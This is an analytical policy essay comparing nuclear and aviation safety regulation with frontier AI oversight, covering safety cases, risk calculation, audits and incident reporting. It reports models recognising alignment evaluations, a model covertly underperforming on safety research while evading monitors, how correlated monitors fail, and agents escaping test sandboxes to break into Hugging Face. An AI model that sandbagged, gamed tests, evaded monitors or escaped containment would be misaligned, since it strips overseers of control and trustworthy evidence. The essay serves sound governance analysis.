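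An operator can also produce a safety case that does not improve safety. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the people operating the aircraft at its home base had not known that the original case existed, and that staff could read the full case only on one computer terminal at the manufacturer. He complained of documents padded to give them a "thud factor", and of authors who set out to show that an aircraft was safe without looking hard for reasons it might not be. ONR reprints his list of failings for its inspectors.

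There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Such evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare with or without safety cases. Most practitioners think the method works, and their opinion deserves some weight, but many of them are paid to write or review safety cases.

### Calculating how often accidents will happen

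An operator who claims that serious accidents will be very rare needs a way to quantify how rare. Probabilistic risk assessment calculates how often accidents will happen from the frequencies of initiating events and the failure rates of safeguards. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

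The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside power, and estimates how often it happens. An event tree then traces what could happen next, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails, until every path ends in a safe plant or an accident.

The analyst finds the probability of each failure branch by drawing a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. Emergency power might fail because neither of two generators starts, or because both have the same contaminated fuel. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must occur together, if they are independent, and adds the probabilities of events that could each cause the failure alone, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. The analyst then multiplies along each path that leads to an accident and adds the results to get the plant's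 accident frequency.

Suppose that an initiating event occurs once in 100 years, and that two safeguards each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. An accident happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the frequency is

- 10^-2 × 10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-6 a year, or once in a million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. The calculation then has two parts:

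- both fail from the shared cause: 0.1 × 10^-2 = 10^-3
- both fail separately: 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.08 × 10^-3

Together these give a probability of about 1.08 × 10^-3. Multiplying this by the frequency of the initiating event gives about 1.1 × 10^-5 accidents a year, or one in roughly 90,000 years. Accidents are eleven times as frequent as before, although neither safeguard is less reliable by itself. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so a third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

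Duplicate safeguards protect against random breakdowns, but a design or software error can disable all of them at once. Nuclear engineers therefore try to vary safeguards as well as duplicate them, for example by backing up an electric pump with one driven by steam. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, tells inspectors to distrust any claim of very high reliability that rests on duplicates alone.

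AI developers often use one model to monitor another, and the two may come from the same family or have been trained on similar data. Deceptive wording that makes the first model fail may then make its monitor fail too. If half the failures were shared, two safeguards that each failed once in 100 times would fail together about once in 200, so adding the monitor would only halve the failure rate. Nobody has a well-established figure for the shared fraction in AI, but a developer could estimate it by running the same attacks against both safeguards and counting how often both fail. A monitor built by another company, or a restriction on what the computer can connect to, would probably share fewer weaknesses with the model.

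McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, also propose using engineers' work on shared failures to assess AI guardrails. They add that an AI system able to speed up AI research could be a common cause of several other dangers, since it might bring forward dangerous abilities in biology and hacking at the same time. An analyst who assessed each danger separately would miss this common cause.

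### How safe is safe enough

A calculated frequency is useful to a regulator only if somebody has decided what frequency is acceptable. British and American regulators have both specified acceptable frequencies in writing.

| Country | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Early death of a person living within a mile of the plant | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| United States | Cancer death of a person living within ten miles | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer |
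| United States | Serious damage to a reactor core | 10^-4 per reactor-year |
| Britain (2026 draft) | Death of any one person from a radiation accident | Upper level 10^-4 a year, lower level 10^-6 |
| Britain (2026 draft) | Accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more | Upper level 10^-5 a year, lower level 10^-7 |

In Britain, ONR regards a risk above the upper level as unacceptable. The operator may continue only if there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon. Otherwise, inspectors will consider shutting the plant down. Inspectors stop asking for improvements if the risk is below the lower level and the estimate is credible. Neither level has legal force, and an operator whose risk falls between them must still do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce it. If the accident in the worked example would kill 100 people, the first calculation puts the risk comfortably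 between the two levels, but including the shared cause raises it just above the upper one.

Operators compare the risks they calculate with the regulator's numerical targets. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* does this as part of the safety report for a British reactor design.

The American figures go back to a long argument over what to compare a reactor with. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed in 1967 that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards compared nuclear plants with coal-fired ones. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from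 a large power station. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output and aim for fewer than two. It also counted deaths in a single large accident more heavily than the same number spread over many small ones.

The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. The core damage figure ranked below the formal goals, and NRC (2000) discusses a staff proposal to make it one of them. Officials and their advisers chose all these numbers by considering other causes of death and the cost of alternatives to nuclear power, rather than deriving them from physics.

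Hardly any government has made such a choice for AI. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan's study for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define an acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its harms, and companies must then show that they meet it. Özcan finds that AI companies mostly govern themselves, with loosely defined danger signs and responses. Even under California's SB 53, large developers choose their own level of risk. A developer that chose this level openly would have to say how many deaths it was prepared to risk for its product, which may be one reason companies prefer to define thresholds by what a model can do.

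### How nuclear engineers came to trust the calculation

Nuclear regulators had to work without these calculations for about thirty years. In the late 1940s an American committee led by the physicist Edward Teller could not calculate the risk of an accident, so it relied on keeping people away from reactors. Its formula, as given by Bartel, set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, needed a radius of five miles. A modern power reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17 miles. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, where the zones extended beyond a very large site.

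In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works proposed to calculate the probability of disaster by examining each small malfunction in the chain leading up to it. Within eight months the company realised that it could not get realistic answers, because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields. General Electric kept trying, but admitted in 1964 that it had failed. The industry later gained a better tool in fault trees, which engineers had developed for the Minuteman missile.

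Expert judgement was no substitute for calculation. In 1971 staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, put the odds of a major core accident at one in 100 million per reactor-year. The Commission then recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's technical advisers, wondered whether they dared attempt such a study before they knew how. In results published in 1975, Rasmussen's team put the odds of serious core damage at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, some 5,000 times the 1971 estimate, although it expected most such accidents to do little harm to the public.

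The Commission had wanted the study partly to reassure people, and the executive summary reflected that aim. As the agency's historian Tom Wellock explains in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the team presented very low probabilities with far more assurance than its limited data allowed. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

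Two months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and much of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and this accident involved both. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman described it as important for licensing, new designs and inspection priorities.

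Engineers thus came to trust the method mainly for finding and ranking weak points, a more modest use than its sponsors had wanted. A fault tree can show that a cheap valve matters more than an expensive pipe even if the final frequency estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

Relying on the final number can still lead to bad decisions. In 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio used a risk calculation to justify postponing an inspection for cracks. Analysts had modelled the cracks they knew about but not corrosion, and the NRC accepted a calculated rise of about 5 in a million in the probability of core damage. When workers inspected the reactor early in 2002, they found that leaking coolant had corroded through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC later estimated the probability of core damage while the hole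 existed at about 6 in 1,000.

### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers began to adapt the safety case to frontier AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues set out the main kinds of argument a developer could use. Buhl and colleagues then described how a developer would write the case, who would review it and who would decide on it. Their paper divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The reviewer should assume that a model is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A safety case differs from a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for all its models. A developer can follow its framework perfectly even if the thresholds are set at the wrong level, so the safety case must also justify the thresholds.

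Their sketch of a case uses an inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Experts list dangerous abilities, and testers look for evidence that the model has any of them. The case would cover a stated version of the model and allow for some later improvements, such as a year's progress in the software tools around it. The developer would have to write a new case for anything beyond that. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of 10^-7 or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Taken literally, this is about as strict as the lower of the two British levels for nuclear sites.

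*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal. A regulator, instead of the developer, would set the acceptable level of risk, and the developer would have to present evidence that it stayed below that level. The evidence would cover how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how the company trained it, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. This is the British nuclear arrangement with a firmer numerical limit.

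Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is close to a safety case. It argued that the company's Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage that might contribute to a later catastrophe, because Claude Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably could not carry out complicated sabotage reliably without detection. Anthropic released an outside review with the report. As in a safety case, separate claims support the conclusion, and a critic can challenge each of them. However, the report described the overall risk in words rather than as a frequency, and Anthropic had already deployed the models it covered.

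Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired, so the case can change the design. Most AI safety cases concern the moment of release and amount to saying that testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in showing it. They also find errors in how AI researchers build their arguments. In one published template, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, without explaining why those results are enough.

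The Hugging Face break-in supports the main complaint of Feakins and colleagues, since a safety case due at release would have come too late, just as a licence would. A case begun earlier would have had to justify running the agents on computers from which they could reach the internet. But Feakins and colleagues may expect too much from good decisions during development. An engine designer knows why an alloy keeps a blade from breaking. An AI developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, and that probably helps, but nobody can yet predict from a training recipe how the finished model will behave. Until somebody can, a safety case for AI will have to rely more on testing than one for an engine does.

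### Missing failure rates and open-ended use

Testing and experience cannot directly confirm a figure like 10^-7 a year. If a system runs for N years without an accident, the usual statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/N a year, so confirming 10^-7 would take some 30 million accident-free years. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, since all the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years. They deal with this by breaking the rare accident down into more common failures that they can count, such as pumps that do not start.

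AI has no comparable data on component failures. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues try to keep the method's rigour without such data. Assessors work through a model's abilities and how each could harm society, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record the assumption behind every estimate. This should help them notice dangers that a few selected tests would miss. However, the probabilities are still expert judgements, and the Atomic Energy Commission's experts were wrong by a factor of thousands about machines they understood much better. The bands are therefore best used to rank dangers.

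Google DeepMind's framework called for a safety case to show that serious incidents would stay below a prescribed number. For something like help with a biological weapon, any number above zero looks too high. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting each occasion on which a safeguard intervenes as an incident. Developers could then collect real data on how often models attempt something forbidden (the equivalent of an initiating event) and set targets for it, although the data would include only the attempts that safeguards detected.

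It is also hard to assess the safety of a frontier model without knowing where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues call traditional safety engineering "downstream", because engineers assess a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its force because it touches frail people, while for the same robot in a factory the most important precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. Work on frontier AI is mostly "upstream", dealing with what a model can do before anyone knows who will use it or what for. A general-purpose model has far more uses than an electric motor, and McDermid and colleagues report from experience that even a motor is hard to assess upstream, because a car may have one motor on an axle or one at each wheel, and each layout fails differently.

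Buhl and colleagues answer that the stated setting can be a broad one, such as access for anyone with a free account. That is logically sound, but the developer must then defend a claim about everything that millions of people might try. The inability argument works fairly well here, since a model that cannot design a weapon cannot do so for anybody. Once the model has the ability, that argument fails and the developer has to rely on safeguards, whose effectiveness depends on who is attacking them. Internal deployment is easier to describe, because the company knows its own staff, computers and permissions, so a regulator that wanted to try out safety cases on AI could reasonably start there.

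### Tests that a model can recognise

A pump behaves in a test as it would in an emergency under the same conditions, but developers cannot assume this of an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

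The figure weakens the evidence from the tests but does not show that the results were false, because a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. By the rule of 3/N, the developer could be confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such situations. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and nobody knows whether the suspicion affected its behaviour, the developer can rely on only the other 40. Forty clean results are compatible with misbehaviour in about 7 per cent of situations. The true rate could be higher still, because the 40 cases that aroused no suspicion were probably not typical.

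A model can also perform below its ability. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when they presented it as capabilities research. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors.

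This weakens the inability argument in particular, because a developer who infers from a low score that a model lacks an ability has to rule out that the model was holding back. The comparison with an earlier model is just as much of a problem for risk calculations. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap, so an analyst who had used its record to predict the next model's behavior would have been wrong.

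Models also do a growing share of the research on which a safety case would rest. ONR already expects nuclear operators to disclose where they have used AI to write or analyse a safety case, and to check the results. An AI developer would need a stricter rule, since the model doing the analysis may be the one under assessment or a closely related one. Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work, and by training a copy of the model on the task to see what it is capable of. In OpenAI's experiment, matched tasks revealed a gap that its monitors had mostly missed.

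### When the hazard works against the safeguards

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that safety engineering is the right model. Engineers use safety cases for aircraft and reactors, where the difficulty is managing a huge number of parts that people understand and can test. An AI system may consist of a few parts, one of them a model that nobody understands well, and the danger is that the model or its users will work against the safeguards. He thinks attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries are too experimental to build on. Feakins and colleagues partly support his view. They note that engineers have historically kept safety and security separate and have found it hard to move from one to the other.

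The worked example shows how much an adversary matters. A safeguard that fails once in 100 demands is good if the demands arrive at random. But a model that could recognise when the safeguard would fail, and wait for that occasion, would get through nearly every time it tried. The failure rate measured in random trials would then be almost useless for estimating the risk.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that a developer can write the case on the assumption that the model is hostile. The developer would then argue that the safeguards hold against it, using evidence from people or other models who had tried their best to break through. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have already sketched such a case. Supporters can add that being unable to write a convincing case is also informative. If nobody can show that a powerful model is safe, the problem is the state of the science,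 and the people deciding whether to deploy the model ought to know that. One contributor to the debate over Shlegeris's objection guessed that a safety case for very powerful but opaque models might bring the risk of catastrophe down to between 1 and 5 per cent, a level that no nuclear regulator would consider for a plant.

Nuclear regulators treat attackers differently from accidents. According to the NRC, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1980 named sabotage among the reasons why nobody could demonstrate extremely low accident frequencies with much confidence. The NRC defines an attacker with certain numbers, weapons and inside help, requires American plants to be able to defeat that attacker, and sends in mock assault teams to check. Plants do not have to estimate how often terrorists will attack. An AI regulator could similarly specify what a hostile model can do and require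 the developer to show that its safeguards would hold. This seems to be the better precedent, and it does not require failure rates. But the NRC can find out fairly well what an armed group can do, whereas an AI regulator would have to test the model to find out what it can do.

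## Inspection, audit and incident reports: how a regulator learns what is happening

A licence application and a safety case describe how the operator intends to run an activity. To find out how it actually runs, regulators of high-hazard industries send inspectors and require operators to report what goes wrong. They use both because inspectors see only a sample of the work, and a report depends on somebody noticing a problem and admitting it.

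### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power station. It began the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after Three Mile Island. The inspectors walk through the control room, sit in on planning meetings and read the maintenance records. The operator must give them an office and prompt access to the plant, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. Inspectors usually move to another site within seven years, because those who stay too long may start to see the plant as its staff do.

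When NRC analysts find a fault, they estimate how much it raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. A rise of less than one in a million gets a green rating and a rise of more than one in 10,000 gets a red one, with two grades in between. The NRC inspects a plant more heavily as its ratings worsen, and can order it to shut down.

Inspectors who work at a plant can still miss a hazard there. The Davis-Besse plant had resident inspectors for most of the years in which leaking coolant was corroding the lid of its reactor. They could examine the lid only during shutdowns, and the operator later accepted that its employees had given the NRC false accounts of how well they had cleaned and checked it.

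Judge, Nitzberg and Russell point out in *When code isn't law* (2024) that a model's behaviour emerges from training, so an inspector cannot check it against a regulation as an engineer checks a design. They still favour an expert agency like those for aviation and nuclear power, which would issue licences, require disclosure of training data and be able to intervene quickly. In the longer run, they want research into AI systems that can be mathematically proven safe.

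AI models are opaque, but inspectors could examine much besides the model. They could read the log of security alerts, ask who decided to restart a test, and check whether thousands of agents shared one password. All three mattered in the Hugging Face break-in.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should examine advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety tests that need access to a model's inner workings, because those tests involve the most sensitive information and the gravest risks. Private firms under public supervision could audit management and security, and run tests that don't need this access. The public bodies would need skilled staff, possibly hundreds in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

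### When the company checks itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of an aircraft design, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. Since 2009 it has mostly authorised company units, rather than individual employees, to do this. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, overseen by an FAA office of some 45 people. Boeing paid the members and managed their careers.

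The Boeing 737 MAX had a new program that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it climbing too steeply. The program relied on one sensor at a time. Late in development, Boeing gave it about four times as much control over the tail, but key FAA engineers kept working from the older description. Faulty readings triggered the program on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

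Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some authorised Boeing employees had known of problems but not told the FAA. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded by giving the FAA more say over who serves in these units and forbidding managers to interfere with them.

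Boeing's engineers probably understood the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, which is the argument for delegation, but what they knew stayed inside the company. AI developers also test their own models and know them best, but no agency appoints the testers, and in the United States the law protects the testers' judgement from their managers only in narrow cases. California's SB 53, for example, protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger.

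### Regulators with two jobs

A regulator may also learn of a problem and have reasons to play it down. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage nuclear power as well as regulate it. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the calculations it relied on. When Congress broke up the Commission in 1974, it gave regulation to the new NRC and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. A few months later Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, out of the Department of Transportation, so the board was free to criticise the department's FAA. Until after the Fukushima accident, Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator had deferred to the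 industry.

Government bodies that test AI are in much the same position. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the department responsible for growing the British technology industry. Both need developers' agreement to get early access to models. The main bills in Congress would put a new AI regulator in Commerce too. The practical argument for this is that Commerce, like the Atomic Energy Commission before it, already employs the relevant experts, while a new agency would take years to hire people who know how to test models.

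Legal separation helps a regulator act independently but does not guarantee that it will. The independent NRC still let Davis-Besse postpone its inspection, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners without giving a reason.

### The White House Accord and outside auditors

The largest attempt so far to give outsiders a regular view into American AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

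- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and sees that the company fixes what they find

The text also asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems. By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which models reached computers they should not have.

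The Accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that its terms invited the companies to police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

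Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December the companies each agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have written the standards to audit against. Each company writes its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

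The value of such an audit would depend mainly on the auditor's access and on who pays. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a model or the software around it may change within days.

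Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can assess mainly one system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out audits at either of the top two levels. The Accord does not specify a level, so a signatory could satisfy it with an audit at the lowest.

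Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, and this conflict of interest has had deadly consequences in high-hazard industries. In 2018 the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection firm, certified that a mining company's waste dam at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed the following January and killed 270 people. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI evaluators may face the same conflict when they sell services to the developers they assess.

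Good experimental evidence shows that changing how auditors are paid changes what they report. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true figure. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Assigning and paying AI auditors this way could work too, though an AI audit is harder to recheck than a chimney reading. Brundage and colleagues call for research on new ways to pay auditors, and for a body with government-approved standards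 that could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

Several proposals would turn parts of this into law. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a framework in which the standards agency NIST would write safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists agents that escape from secure test environments among the dangers the standards must address. An audit at release, like a licence required at release, would come too late to prevent such escapes, although the framework also includes continuous testing. The table compares the main measures.

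| Measure | Status, December 2026 | What it provides | Who could order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Law | Incident reports within 15 days | No agency; a court can fine the developer |
| RAISE Act, New York | Law from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | No agency; a court can fine the developer |
| AI Act, European Union | Law | Incident reports, evaluations by the Commission | European Commission, for models on the market |
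| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal teams and outside auditors | The company's own board |
| American and British testing institutes | Voluntary | Government tests by agreement | Nobody, formally |
| Cantwell framework | Outline | Federal standards, audit before release | A failed audit would bar release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Government evaluation of advanced models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
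| Senate draft with a duty of care | Draft | Legal duty on AI companies | Federal government, by blocking a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Emergency shutdown | Department of Homeland Security |

In July, the FRONTIER Act relied on licensed private assessors instead of a public regulator. It has since moved somewhat closer to the nuclear arrangement. The Kill Switch Act would add the strongest power, ordering a shutdown, but an official can use it only after learning that something is wrong. While OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's computers, OpenAI did not know they were there, and Hugging Face had detected an intruder but did not know whose it was.

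### Reporting what goes wrong

An American nuclear operator must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours of a significant event, depending on its seriousness, and usually send a written analysis within 60 days. Operators must report even events that hurt nobody, such as the discovery that a safety system would not have worked if needed. The NRC publishes most of the reports.

Collecting reports achieves little unless someone reads them and warns other operators. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the control room staff misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. Almost the same sequence caused the meltdown there 18 months later.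 The NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience only after that accident.

Aviation learned a similar lesson in December 1974, when an airliner descending towards Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

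When the FAA asked pilots to report their mistakes, many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports instead. Its staff remove the names before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

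A confidential system for AI would need a similarly harmless recipient, and none exists. It would also be hard to hide who was reporting. Thousands of airline crews fly the same routes, but if an engineer reported that a thousand agents had attacked another company, readers could guess the employer from a short list. Confidential reports might work better for the small, common failures that happen in every laboratory, such as an agent using a password it happened to find.

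Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the agency's *FY2027 Budget Submission*. The statute, published by GovInfo, lets the NTSB subpoena witnesses and evidence. Manufacturers and airlines lend it experts, but the NTSB writes the conclusions. Courts may not use its report as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

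The NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA or Congress decides whether to act on them. After a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the Board issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). When a provision in a defence bill threatened to undo some of the safety improvements, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly called it "a safety whitewash", according to WBHM's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes*. An investigator who relied on the goodwill of the people involved for access would find it hard to speak so bluntly.

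### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if it puts lives in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is injured, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

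The reports are also hard for anyone else to learn from. CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, that companies may remove trade secrets from the versions legislators see, and that the state will publish its first summary in 2027. The NRC, by contrast, lets all operators read about each other's faults.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different definition of an incident, based on the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to the most serious threats. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an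 emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

This definition covers near misses, because a broken assumption is reportable even when nobody is hurt. The scheme also includes a power to compel changes, which the NTSB lacks and which in aviation belongs to the FAA. The definition's weakness is that the developer writes the claims. A vague case would produce few incidents, and a detailed one might produce more than the agency could read. Ortega limits the scheme to publicly released models, but allows that developers could write such cases for internal deployment too.

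### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents in OpenAI's tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. They could use an internal store of software packages, and some found that they could leave messages in it and reach the internet through it. Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published after its investigation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
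|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet through the store | A team inside OpenAI noticed at about that time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using the store as a message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the store, and rebuilds it | OpenAI and the store's maker |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume; agents find another way out | Nobody |
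| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an unknown intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public and the police |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and finds the connection | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that autonomous AI agents had attacked it and said it did not know which model was behind them. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe.

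Neither company had to report anything to an AI regulator. At a hearing in August, a deputy director of California's emergency services office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. If the law's definition of a reportable incident had covered the first escape to the internet on 26 May, a report would have been due within 15 days, by about 10 June, a month before the attack. Under Ortega's 24-hour limit, it would have been due by the end of May.

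OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the break-in promptly once it had made the connection. But its statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) described only the break-in, not the escapes of May and June, which became public in August. OpenAI also said that the models had been trying to get the answers to their test, an explanation that outside investigators later corrected.

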